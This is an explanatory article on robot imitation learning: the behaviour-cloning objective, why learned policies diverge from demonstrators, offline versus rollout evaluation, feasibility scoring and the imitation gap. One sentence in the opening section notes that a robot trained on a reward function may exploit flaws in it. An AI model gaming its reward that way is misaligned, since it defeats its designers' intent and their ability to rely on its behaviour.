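# Why a learned policy fails to copy its human demonstrator, and what that means for the choice of training objective

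## Imitation learning and the list of reasons it can fall short

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a skill from recordings of someone performing it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes ALVINN, Pomerleau's camera-based driving system, as one of the field's earliest and most influential applications.

People demonstrate tasks to robots because the alternatives are often worse. An engineer can rarely write down the right action for every situation a robot may meet. The engineer could instead write a reward function and let the robot learn by trial and error to increase its reward, but the robot may exploit any flaw in the function, and the trials can be costly or, near people, dangerous. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) explains that it can be easier and safer to show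 the robot what to do.

Imitation learning is still used with large pretrained models, including vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. According to *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), these models depend on expert trajectories to adapt them to a particular task or robot, and policies trained only by imitation often perform poorly in conditions their demonstrations did not cover.

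### Policy, demonstration and rollout

As an example, suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup and set it down on a marked spot. This is a simplified version of the household task used as an illustration in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026). A camera and joint sensors supply a new observation at every step. The *policy* is the rule that turns each observation into an action, such as moving the wrist slightly or closing the gripper. Here it is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written as θ in the formulas below. The network outputs probabilities rather than a single command. The probability that the policy takes action *a* in state *s* is written π(a|s). Strictly, the state includes facts that no camera shows, such as the weight of the cup, but Santana uses *s* for whatever the policy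 receives, as do the formulas below.

A *demonstration* is a recording of someone competent doing the task, with the situation and the action taken at each step. The *demonstrator* is usually a human, but can also be a scripted controller or an already trained policy. In *teleoperation*, the human controls the robot, for example with a joystick, so the recording contains commands the robot can execute rather than the movements of human fingers. Paul Christiano's essay *Against mimicry*, which discusses AI systems that copy their users, uses the same approach, in which a user who works by remote control produces outputs in exactly the AI's format. The user may still see things that the machine's sensors miss. Christiano doesn't think this is a major obstacle, because the learner can predict the user's behaviour from the readings it has. This defines what the learner should aim at, but doesn't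 supply the missing information.

In a *rollout*, the trained policy controls the arm without the operator. Each action changes the scene, and the policy chooses its next action from an observation of the changed scene. If the gripper nudges the cup two centimetres to the left, the policy must act on the cup in its new position. The policy's own actions therefore determine which scenes the camera records, whereas the operator's actions determined them during the demonstrations. *Imitation error* is any difference between what the policy does and what the demonstrator would have done, in single actions or in the final outcome.

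### The behaviour-cloning objective

The plainest form of imitation learning is *behaviour cloning*, which treats the recordings as a long sheet of questions with answers. The engineer cuts the demonstrations into M separate pairs, each a state and the action that the demonstrator took there, shuffles them, and adjusts the parameters so as to make this average as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} -\ln \pi(a_j \mid s_j, \theta)$$

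Each term penalizes the policy for giving the demonstrated action a low probability. The penalty is zero if that probability is one, 0.69 if it is a half, and 4.6 if it is one in a hundred. Trying every setting of θ is impossible, so training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small parameter change that would lower the average penalty fastest, calculated each time on a small random batch of pairs. For continuous actions, such as the speed of a joint, engineers commonly use the squared distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's as the penalty. If the policy's output is a bell curve of fixed width centered on its most likely action, the probability-based penalty equals the squared distance between that action and the demonstrator's times a constant, plus another constant.

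Now suppose that the recordings were unlimited. For any state the data would then contain all the actions the demonstrator takes there, in their true proportions, π_E(a|s). The average penalty at that state splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_a \pi_E(a\mid s)\,\ln \pi(a\mid s,\theta) \;=\; H\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s,\theta)\big)$$

The term H is the entropy of the demonstrator's behaviour, the average surprise that would remain even for someone who knew the demonstrator's action probabilities exactly. Training cannot change H, because H does not depend on θ. The other term is the *KL divergence* from demonstrator to policy, the additional surprise that arises when the policy's probabilities differ from the demonstrator's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Training can therefore reduce the average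 surprise only by reducing the KL divergence.

Suppose the operator takes the cup by the handle in 80% of cases and by the rim in 20%, with nothing in the scene to tell the cases apart. A policy that uses the two grips in the same proportions has an average penalty of 0.50, all of it entropy. A policy that chooses each grip half the time has a penalty of 0.69. A policy that goes for the handle 99% of the time has an even higher penalty, 0.93, although it nearly always picks the operator's more common grip. The average penalty is lowest when the policy matches the full distribution of the demonstrator's behaviour, including rare habits.

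The argument for a perfect copy holds only if some setting of θ reproduces the demonstrator's probabilities, training finds that setting, and the pairs are plentiful and come from the demonstrator whose behaviour the engineer wants. It also applies only to states in the recordings, because the average is taken over those states. The average doesn't directly constrain the policy's behaviour in other states, which a rollout may well reach.

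### The list of 2019

A 2019 comment thread on issue 62 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research, contains an informal but useful list of the ways these conditions fail. The thread concerned Christiano's essay, whose central example is a robot that cannot match a human at stacking blocks. One participant asked whether the obstacle was meant to be the robot's body or the model's inability to represent the human's policy, and doubted that the latter would be a big issue.

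The reply was that a robot may fail to learn the right policy even though its action space, the set of movements available to it, contains everything the policy requires. It listed four possible reasons and ended with "etc." The model may have too little *capacity*, so that no setting of its parameters reproduces what the demonstrator does. There may be too little training data, so that a policy that fits the recorded cups fails on a new one. Training may have got stuck in a *local optimum*, a setting that no small change improves although a better one exists. Or the robot may have learned from *robot play*, recordings of its own undirected movements, in which nothing resembles the human's way of doing the task. Such recordings may show many cups sliding and toppling but none being lifted by the handle and put down where it belongs.

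This list comes from a remark in a conversation, has no experiment behind it, and leaves out a lot. It is useful because it separates failures that look alike from outside. For example, a robot may drop a cup in the same way whether its model lacks capacity or was trained on too little data.

The doubt about capacity also received an answer in the thread. Christiano's worry, another participant explained, was mostly about copying an amplified agent. The essay itself proposes, as a cure for demonstrators who are not very good at a task, that the AI should imitate a human who has the help of another AI. If the resulting model then helps the human to produce the next round of demonstrations, the demonstrator improves with every round, and a model of given size must sooner or later fail to keep up. Someone who expects a network to have room enough for one person's way of handling cups can still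 accept this. (The thread also holds an argument about whether imitation or maximisation gives the safer incentives, which is a separate dispute.)

### What textbooks and surveys add

Santana's textbook has its own list, which shares two reasons with the older one: a network may lack the capacity to replicate the demonstrator's decisions, and a finite set of demonstrations may not cover the variations of the task. It does not include local optima or play data. Most of the reasons it adds come from the physical world: the same action in seemingly the same state can have different results, sensors are noisy and show only part of the scene, and commands arrive late or in coarse steps.

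The list also includes the demonstrator's own faults. Human operators overshoot, hesitate and move jerkily, partly because a joystick gives them only crude control. Unlike the other causes, these faults make the robot perform badly even when the policy has no imitation error. Anyone who judges the policy by how often the cup reaches its target will therefore mistake the demonstrator's faults for failures of learning.

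Gammelli and colleagues raise a related difficulty, inconsistency, and note that the "expert" may be a mixture of several. If one operator always takes the handle and another always takes the rim, the pooled recordings define a target that is an even split in every early state, which matches neither of them. A policy that samples each action independently may start towards the handle and then switch to the rim, which neither operator ever did. This can happen even when the objective works exactly as written, because the separate state-action pairs don't record which operator produced them.

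A policy that remembered its last few steps could stay with the grip it had begun. Gao and colleagues therefore include the length of the policy's history in their checklist for failed imitation, along with the length of its action chunks, which is the number of future actions it commits to before observing again. The checklist also includes data coverage, training choices and deployment shift. History matters in the cup task too, since a single image cannot show whether the cup is already sliding. Santana recommends feeding the network several recent observations at once, or using a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past forward. A lack of memory can be considered a lack of capacity in the broad sense, because a policy without memory cannot represent a demonstrator who relies on it, but giving the network ten times the parameters would not help if it still saw only a single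 image. According to Gammelli and colleagues, what a policy can express also depends on whether it is a linear function or a neural network, and may depend on whether it outputs motor commands or more abstract actions.

*Deployment shift* means that the situations a robot faces in use differ from those in the recordings. *Static In, Dynamic Out* (2026), a paper on robots that handle moving objects, separates two sources of this shift. The robot may cause it through compounding error, in which small mistakes carry the robot into unfamiliar states where it makes larger ones. Or the world may change even though the robot makes no mistakes, as when a cup that stood still in all the demonstrations is now on a conveyor belt. The 2019 list includes neither source because it covers only reasons a robot might never learn the right policy. The newer lists also cover policies that learned their recordings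 well but then faced situations the recordings did not contain.

### What depends on the cause

Gao and colleagues repeatedly use a hypothetical example in which the gripper closes and the cup is not in it. They insist that this is an outcome, not a cause. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable for the cup, or the arm may have moved too late. Real experiments leave the same ambiguity. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) reports that a robot's responsiveness to a relocated target varied with the circumstances of its own movement and could drop. The researchers write that uneven coverage of the combinations of robot state and target position is a plausible explanation, but their probe measured behaviour, not the density of the training data. Missing information about time, prediction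 errors, motor delays and weakness at the static version of the task could all contribute.

The remedy depends on why the policy falls short. More demonstrations help a policy that has seen too few cups. They do little for a network that is too small, since they only specify more precisely a behavior it cannot represent, and they do nothing for a motor that responds late. No number of demonstrations with stationary objects can teach a policy how objects move, so *Static In, Dynamic Out* uses a separate predictor for the object's future position.

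Even when more demonstrations are the right solution, it helps to know which ones to collect. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) describes running a base policy first, finding the conditions in which it failed, and collecting new demonstrations there. Some failures were easy to predict. In a sorting task, the robot struggled when cubes and containers were in places that the human demonstrations seldom covered. Other failures were surprising. In a nut-assembly task, a rotation procedure that made the demonstrations simpler could also accidentally shift the nut and leave the policy in an unfamiliar state. The paper cautiously suggests that adding data without knowing the failure conditions may not be enough.

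The cause of the failure also determines what the policy does instead. In Christiano's words, the result depends on "how it approximates an objective that it cannot exactly meet". His own robot, which scores best as an imitator by copying only the human's failures with the blocks, is one possible result, and the 2019 reply pointed out that not every cause on its list would lead there. The form of the objective suggests how the results might differ. A network with plenty of data but too little capacity should settle on the compromise with the lowest average penalty, at the expense of rare situations, which contribute little to the average. A large network with few demonstrations may follow the operator closely in the middle of the table and do something arbitrary at the edge. A policy that can draw only on robot play might shove the cup to the marked spot, because the recordings contain shoving.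 If training gets stuck in a local optimum, the substitute behaviour can depend on the random initial parameters, so two runs on the same demonstrations may fail in different ways.

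## Measuring the gap and finding its cause

An engineer looking for the cause can start by measuring the policy's performance in three places, because a policy can do well in one and badly in another.

### Three measurements

*Training error* is the average difference between the policy's actions and the operator's on the demonstrations used for training. *Held-out error* is the same average on demonstrations that the engineer kept out of training. Both need only recordings, so they are *offline* measures. *Success rate* is the share of rollouts in which the cup ends up on the marked spot. Measuring it requires a robot and someone to put the cup back after every attempt.

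Training error can be low because the network has memorised a handful of recordings. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of one task, where a low-cost arm picks up a green ball from among red ones and drops it in a basket. The policies trained on 12 demonstrations fitted them almost perfectly and succeeded least often. For ACT, a network that directly predicts a sequence of future actions, the rank correlation between training loss and success was +0.86. Rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 to +1, so ACT policies that fitted their training recordings less closely tended to succeed more often.

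A policy can also have low held-out error and still fail on the robot, because held-out demonstrations contain only situations that the operator got into. One version of Diffusion Policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from a random sequence, had the lowest held-out error in Cowling's study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. In 96% of its rollouts, the arm never left its rest pose. No demonstration contains this failure, since the operator always moved eventually. But the recordings did contain idle moments before the first movement, when holding still was correct, and a policy that never starts scores well on those. When Cowling cut these idle moments from the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70, an improvement that held-out error did not reflect.

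The failure also occurs in systems other than the one cheap arm. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) describes a much larger policy that never left its starting pose in 89 of 200 simulated attempts to turn a cup upside down.

### Fidelity and task success

*Fidelity* is how closely the policy's behaviour matches the demonstrator's, which is different from how well the policy does the task. Suppose the operator lifts the cup ten centimetres before carrying it across the table, and the policy lifts it twenty. The policy's action error is large for much of the run, but the cup still arrives. An error of a few millimetres while the gripper closes hardly changes the average action error but can make the grasp fail.

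Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, used this difference to build a better offline measure. An AI model marks the short stretches of each held-out demonstration in which precision matters, such as grasping and insertion. The measure counts errors only in those stretches, after adjusting for timing and for how the robot executes the policy's predictions. Across 27 simulated policies, its rank correlation with success was −0.87, against −0.61 for the ordinary squared error (−1 would be ideal). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that, because the measure still compares the policy with a recording, it can misjudge a policy that solves the task in a valid way that no demonstrator used. Its correlations with success were also weaker and less consistent when different operators had recorded the training and the held-out demonstrations.

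If only the cup's final position matters, success is the better measure. But a success criterion covers only what someone wrote into it. A policy that sweeps the cup past a wine glass counts as fully successful, even if the operator always went around the glass. An engineer who chose imitation to keep such unstated habits also has to measure fidelity.

### How well offline error predicts success

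Offline error seems to work best for comparing versions of one policy from a single training run. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, tested an early and a late version of a towel-folding policy. The late version's squared error on held-out data was only 16% lower, but it succeeded in 92% of 50 rollouts, against 56% for the early one. The error ranked the versions correctly but gave little idea of how much the policy had improved. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, ordinary squared error also put five versions with different amounts of training in the correct order.

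Comparisons between policies with different training data are less reliable. When Huang and colleagues varied the amount of data, ordinary squared error ranked the policies almost backwards, with a correlation of +0.90 between error and success. Cowling found that error fell and success rose with more demonstrations, as expected, but error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, error did not predict success at all.

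Cowling's ranking by offline error was also inverted across different kinds of policy, again with a correlation of +0.90 between error and success. Part of this is an artefact, because the errors were averaged over 24 future steps for some policies and 100 for others. For SmolVLA and π0.5, they were averaged over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, these two policies had almost equal held-out errors, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. Among rollouts in which the arm moved at all, the rates were 71% and 73%. Offline error therefore reflected how well the policies performed once the arm moved, but not how often it failed to start.

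The training loss can be a worse guide than action error. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the loss measures how well the network repairs deliberately corrupted actions. On held-out demonstrations, this loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the actions the policies produced stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every one of these runs a tenth of the way through.

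These results come from one task on one arm, in dimmer light than the demonstrations. Cowling also ran only the final version of each policy on the robot, although *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), the earlier study that supplied the policies, had noted that a proper test needs intermediate versions too. But other evidence supports Cowling's results. Gao and colleagues cite a comparison of six versions of a Google robot's policies in which action error correlated at only 0.308 with real success, with the sign flipped so that 1 is ideal. The correlation was 0.924 for a simulation made to look like the real scene. Cowling advises using held-out action error to decide when to stop training and to catch broken runs, but choosing between policies by running them on the robot.

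### Splitting the error into parts

Learning theory offers a way to split imitation error by cause. Let E_D(π) be the average KL divergence from demonstrator to policy over all the states the demonstrator tends to visit, whether or not anyone recorded them. Let E_π(π) be the same average over the states the policy visits in its own rollouts. Three policies matter: π\*, the best that any setting of the parameters can give; π̂, the one that fits the actual recordings best; and π, the one that training delivered. Then

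$$E_\pi(\pi)=\underbrace{E_D(\pi^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{E_D(\hat\pi)-E_D(\pi^*)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{E_D(\pi)-E_D(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{E_\pi(\pi)-E_D(\pi)}_{\text{own states}}$$

The equation is exact, because the intermediate terms cancel.

*Approximation error* is the error of the best policy in the class, which is above zero when the class is misspecified. *Estimation error* arises because a finite set of recordings contains chance patterns, and the policy that fits the recordings best also fits those patterns. *Optimisation error* arises when training does not find the best fit. It can be negative, since a policy that fits the recordings less closely may have copied fewer chance patterns. The last term is the additional error in states that the policy's own actions lead to, and it can grow with the length of the task.

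Nobody can calculate these terms for a large network, because π\* and π̂ are unknown. An engineer can only vary one thing at a time and see which error changes.

### Five tests, in order

The first test is to replay a demonstration. The engineer puts the cup exactly where it stood in the demonstration and sends the recorded commands to the arm, without running the policy. If the arm drops the cup, the problem is probably in the motors, the calibration or the recording, none of which appears in the equation. If it succeeds, the hardware can do the task from that starting position.

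Next, the engineer trains a larger network on the same demonstrations. If training and held-out error both fall, the smaller network lacked capacity. If only training error falls, the larger network has memorised more, and the problem is probably too little data.

The third test is to add demonstrations. If held-out error falls towards training error, the policy had estimation error. Training error may rise a little because a larger set is harder to fit. In Cowling's study, increasing the number of demonstrations from 12 to 200 cut held-out action error by 31 to 40%. If the two errors have already converged at a high value, more demonstrations of the same kind will not help.

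The next step is to train for longer. If the error keeps falling, training had not finished. If the error has levelled off, the engineer can restart from parameters near a known solution, such as those of a same-sized network trained to copy a larger one, as in distillation experiments. If the error then stays below its earlier level, the network could represent a better policy but ordinary training had failed to find it, and any earlier conclusion that the network had too little capacity was wrong.

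Finally, the engineer runs the policy, saves the states it reaches and asks the operator what she would have done in each. If the policy's error is much higher there than on held-out demonstrations, its own actions are taking it into states it cannot handle. The engineer can then add the operator's answers to the training data and repeat the cycle, a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Santana presents as the interactive extension of behaviour cloning.

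### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Errors are average distances between the policy's commanded gripper position and the operator's.

| Test | Training error | Held-out error | Successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 50 demonstrations | 6 mm | 9 mm | 8 |
| Replay of recorded commands | – | – | 19 |
| Large network, 50 demonstrations | 2 mm | 9 mm | 8 |
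| Small network, 200 demonstrations | 7 mm | 8 mm | 9 |
| Large network, 200 demonstrations | 3 mm | 4 mm | 11 |
| The same, trained ten times longer | 3 mm | 4 mm | 11 |
| The same, with operator's labels added | 3 mm | 4 mm | 18 |

The replay rules out the arm as the cause. Using a larger network alone leaves held-out error at 9 mm, and adding data alone lowers it only to 8 mm. Doing both lowers it to 4 mm, because the small network could not use the additional demonstrations and the large one had too few to learn from without them. Longer training has no effect. The policy still fails in 9 of 20 rollouts because its error, measured against the operator's labels, is 15 mm in the states it reaches. Retraining with those labels lowers the error in those states to 5 mm, and the policy then succeeds in 18 of 20 rollouts.

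### Where the tests mislead

As the example shows, a larger model may need more data before its extra capacity helps. Data and training time also interact. In Cowling's study, ten times more training reduced held-out action error by at most 4% with 12 demonstrations, but by 29% for one version of Diffusion Policy with 200 demonstrations. A training time that is long enough for a small dataset may therefore be too short for a large one.

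A larger network also takes longer to compute each action, so it can copy the operator better and still do worse on the robot. Gao and colleagues cite a case in which speed seems to have mattered more than numerical precision. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, succeeded in 71.3% of rollouts at its normal precision and in 71.9% with its parameters stored in four bits each. With eight bits, which is more precise than four, it succeeded in only 58.1%. Its developers blamed the eight-bit version's extra computation, which slowed the robot's responses.

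Replay can fail even when the robot works properly if the task needs constant correction, because replay doesn't adjust for a cup that starts a millimetre off. In the labelling test, the operator's answers add training data, so an improvement may come from the amount of data rather than the states it covers. Training a second copy of the policy with the same number of extra pairs from ordinary demonstrations would separate the two explanations.

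### How many rollouts are enough

In the invented example, the rise from 8 to 11 successes could easily be luck. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a confidence interval. For an observed success rate p̂ in n rollouts, the Wilson interval, which Cowling uses, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 16 successes in 20 it runs from 58% to 92%. A rival with 12 successes in 20 has an interval from 39% to 78%. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this wide would still appear in roughly three experiments out of ten.

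*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) works through a similar case, in which one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17. A Bayesian analysis gave a probability of 0.11 that the lower-scoring policy was actually better. Readers of published work often cannot make this calculation because the number of trials is missing. In a survey of robot hands, Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, found that only 70 of 113 papers gave the number of trials behind a success rate.

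The number of rollouts needed depends mostly on the size of the difference in success rates. The tests that Snyder and colleagues compared needed only 17 to 23 rollouts per policy to separate the towel-folding policies, which succeeded in 56% and 92% of attempts. The tests could not separate two policies that put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of attempts, even after 100 rollouts of each. A standard test at the 5% level needs about 356 rollouts per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 60% and 70%.

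An engineer who gets an unclear result from such a test cannot just add ten rollouts and test again, because each repeated test raises the chance of finding a significant difference by luck. Sequential tests account for this repetition, so the engineer can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) ext.ends these tests to scores for partial progress, since a policy that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero. In the paper's experiments, the extended tests needed up to 70% fewer rollouts than fixed-size tests.

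Running more rollouts of one policy doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Cowling trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random seed. The arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten rollouts, while held-out action error differed by about 1%. If an engineer trains one small and one large network and compares them on the robot, any difference may therefore come from the seed rather than the network size. Each of the tests above needs several training runs for each option it compares.

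## Differences in body and senses between human and robot

Replaying a demonstration works as a test only if the recording contains robot commands. Many recordings don't, because it is often easier for a person to do the task with her own hand, or with a hand-held copy of the robot's gripper, while cameras track its position. The recording then shows where the hand or gripper went, but not which commands, if any, would move a robot arm along the same path. So before training, the engineer has to check whether the robot can perform the demonstrated motion.

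### Motions the robot cannot perform

A human hand can move faster than a robot arm, reach outside its workspace, or turn in ways that the robot's joints don't allow. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (Cao, Hao et al., 2021) defines a step from one state to the next as *feasible* if the robot has some action that produces it. In the paper's example, a seven-joint arm puts a book on a shelf, either by lifting it over the books already there or by reaching around them. A three-joint arm can copy the first path but not the second. If it follows the second path as closely as it can, it may hit the other books, so an infeasible demonstration can do harm as well as waste the demonstrator's time.

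Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2025), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface*, estimate feasibility with two models of the robot. The arm first follows random paths through its workspace for about two and a half hours. From these movements, an inverse dynamics model learns which command takes the gripper from one pose (its position and orientation) to the next. Engineers can train such models on robot play too. A forward model learns the opposite relation, from a pose and a command to the resulting pose. For each step of a human demonstration, the inverse model then supplies a command, and the forward model predicts the pose p̃ that this command would produce. The score compares the prediction with the pose p that the human actually reached:

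$$w_t=\exp\left(-\frac{|\tilde p_{t+1}-p_{t+1}|}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Suppose the human moves the gripper eight centimetres in one step and the arm can manage only five. The inverse model was never trained on a command that covers eight, so the predicted pose falls about three centimetres short and the score drops. A perfect match scores 1, an error of 2σ² scores 0.37, and an error three times as large scores 0.05. The engineer sets how strict the score is by trying different values of σ.

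If either of the two models is inaccurate, a motion that the robot could easily perform may score badly. The calculation also restarts from the human's pose at every step, although the robot might never have reached that pose. Cao and colleagues avoid this by training a policy to follow each whole demonstration as closely as the robot can, then scoring the distance between the two paths. They give every step in a demonstration the same score, because once the robot has fallen behind, its later steps will be off target even where the human's movement was feasible. This requires an additional round of reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns by trial and error.

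### Feedback to the demonstrator

Takahashi and colleagues used their score to colour the path shown on a screen after each demonstration, marking its less feasible parts. During training, they multiplied the penalty for each step by the score, so infeasible steps counted for less. Four people demonstrated how to insert a pipette into a vial with an opening 20 millimetres wide, 50 times with the display and 50 times without. The robot then made 30 attempts with each resulting policy. With neither aid it succeeded in 56 of 120 attempts. Weighting alone raised this to 75, the display alone to 102, and the two together to 112.

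Success rates varied a lot between demonstrators. Without either aid, one person's demonstrations led to 87% success and another's to 20%, which rose to 90% with both aids. All four had been told about the robot's range and speed beforehand, so knowing these limits was evidently not enough to keep them within the limits.

A larger, later study, *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2026), added a handle that vibrates during infeasible movements. Fifteen people moved a peg from one vial to another around an obstacle and traced a circle without exceeding the arm's top speed. Each person did both tasks without feedback and then with one kind of feedback. In the peg task, policies succeeded in 90% of attempts when demonstrators had both display and vibration, 78% with the display alone, 66% with vibration alone, and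 none of 150 attempts without feedback. In the circle task, the rates were 88%, 60%, 80% and 27%, in the same order. Vibration helped more than the display with speed, which a person can correct immediately. In the peg task, vibration alone produced the most feasible motions, but they varied more between demonstrations, which probably made them harder to learn from.

Everyone did the round without feedback first, so practice may explain part of the improvement, but probably not most of it. In the earlier study, feasibility stayed low through all 50 demonstrations when people had no display.

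The 2026 study also replaced the gradual weights with cut-offs. Training ignored every step that scored below 0.7, and every demonstration with ten such steps in a row. With all the demonstrations, this hardly changed the success rate (90% against 88% for the peg, and 88% either way for the circle). With only the first half of them, it raised success from 32% to 76% for the peg and from 36% to 64% for the circle. The first half had fewer demonstrations, and they came from people who were still learning what the robot could do, so more of the motions were worth discarding. Better demonstrations seem to make the filter largely unnecessary, at least on these two tasks.

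A walking robot is harder to model than an arm because its movement depends on balance and contact with the ground. In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026) therefore judge feasibility from what the robot has already done. As the robot practises in simulation, a network learns to compress and reconstruct its movements. The network reconstructs a movement well only if it is familiar, so the robot can probably make a demonstrated movement that the network reconstructs well. The policy earns a reward for movements that a classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's, and the classifier's training gives less weight to demonstrations with a high reconstruction error.

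A low weight may also mean only that the robot hasn't tried a movement yet. In one test, a simulated moving point had speed limits that determined which demonstrations were feasible. The average weight of the feasible demonstrations rose from 0.14 early in training to 0.92 at the end, while that of the infeasible ones rose only from 0.02 to 0.14. A real four-legged robot picked up an object in 30 of 40 attempts using the method, compared with 6 of 40 using each of two rival methods. However, the demonstrations deliberately included movements that would be difficult for the robot, which favours a method designed to discount them. Takebayashi and colleagues also note that the estimate doesn't account for the surroundings, though a step that is feasible on a clear floor may be impossible next to a table.

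### A demonstrator who sees more

A robot can be physically capable of a motion but lack the information to tell when to make it. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, use the term *imitation gap* for the difference between a teacher's policy and its copy that arises when the teacher acts on information the learner lacks. They illustrate it with a one-dimensional "lighthouse" world with positions from −N to N. The learner starts at 0, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there, but the learner sees only *i* positions in each direction.

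Suppose *N* is 10 and *i* is 1. The learner's best strategy is to pick a side and walk nine steps, until it can see the end. Half the time the goal is there, one step further on. Otherwise the learner turns round and walks 19 steps to the other end. On average, this strategy takes 19 steps in total, compared with the teacher's 10. The teacher never has to search, so its demonstrations don't include this strategy.

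Now suppose the training data cover the whole corridor, with the goal equally often at either end. In the middle, the teacher's correct action is "left" in half the cases and "right" in the other half, and nothing that the learner observes separates them. As with the cup's handle and rim, the average penalty is lowest when the policy matches these proportions. Weihs and colleagues prove the general result for a learner that can represent every policy based on its observations. If *f(s)* is what the learner observes in state *s*, the best copy is

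$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(o)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(s)\mid f(s)=o\big]$$

The copy averages the teacher's action probabilities over all the states that look the same to the learner. In the corridor, it steps left or right at random until it sees an end, which takes (N − i)² = 81 steps on average by the standard formula for a random walk. If the learner can remember which end it has seen, it then walks directly to the goal in another 10 steps. The total is about 91 steps, compared with 19 for a sensible search. If the actions were velocities and the penalty were squared distance, the copy would do even worse. It would stand still, because full speed left and full speed right average to zero.

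Plain recordings of the teacher's walks lead to a different failure. In every recording, the teacher keeps going in the direction of its first step. A learner that remembers its own first step will do the same, and half the time it will reach an end without a goal, which never happens in the recordings. Labels from the teacher, collected as in DAgger, would teach the learner to turn around at the empty end. But they would also make it step randomly in the middle again, since its own first step is unrelated to where the goal is.

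### Where an accurate prediction is a bad policy

Christiano replied to the problem of differing senses that the learner can still predict the user from its own readings. The lighthouse copy does this. It lacks the teacher's information, so even odds are the correct prediction of what the teacher will do. No other policy with the same observations would have a lower average penalty, but the prediction is a poor guide to action.

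The reply can work if the robot's readings reveal the hidden fact indirectly, as when a rise in motor current shows that the cup is heavy. It can also work if the fact matters little, as when the operator chooses between two equally good grips for reasons of her own. It fails when a robot that lacks the fact should do something that an operator who knows it would never do, such as search, slow down or look again.

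In another example from Weihs and colleagues, imitation does harm. An agent faces four doors. One gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a fixed code, which the agent must discover by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their order changes every time. A teacher who knows the order always opens the door that gives 2. An agent that imitates the teacher without knowing the order opens one of these three at random and gets −0.67 on average. It would get 1 if it ignored the teacher and learned the code.

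A larger network or more recordings from the same teacher would not help in either example, though the imitation gap can look like the result of a network that is too small. An engineer who suspects that the demonstrator used a particular fact hidden from the network can test this by adding the fact to the network's input. If held-out error then falls sharply, the demonstrator was probably using that fact or something closely related to it.

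The failure comes from the difference in information between teacher and learner, not from limited senses alone. In a two-dimensional version of the lighthouse task, Weihs and colleagues found that learners became nearly optimal when they copied a teacher with the same range of sight. Learners did much worse when the teacher could see even slightly farther, although the largest differences did not always produce the worst results.

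### The gap in driving

Human drivers and self-driving cars sense different things. A driver may react to a horn that the car has no microphone to detect, while the car's sensors cover her blind spots. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that learns in fog from recordings made in clear weather. The recorded driver could see far ahead and had no reason to slow down, so the car doesn't learn to slow down in fog.

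Grislain and colleagues built their benchmark on a simulator that replays traffic recorded in six American cities. They trained policies on about 153,000 scenes and tested them on about 44,000 others. They deliberately widened the gap by restricting what the simulated car could observe. They compared behaviour cloning alone with cloning plus a simple reward, which subtracts one point for each moment that the car overlaps another vehicle or is off the road. The table gives the percentage of scenes with at least one such event.

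| What the car observes | Collision, cloning | Collision, with penalties | Off road, cloning | Off road, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.2 | 21.2 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Circle of 6 m | 23.5 | 22.7 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Circle of 4 m | 24.3 | 24.3 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| Cone of 4 m | 25.2 | 24.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| Own position with added noise | 22.3 | 20.9 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| Other vehicles hidden 70% of the time | 23.0 | 21.7 | 8.0 | 6.9 |

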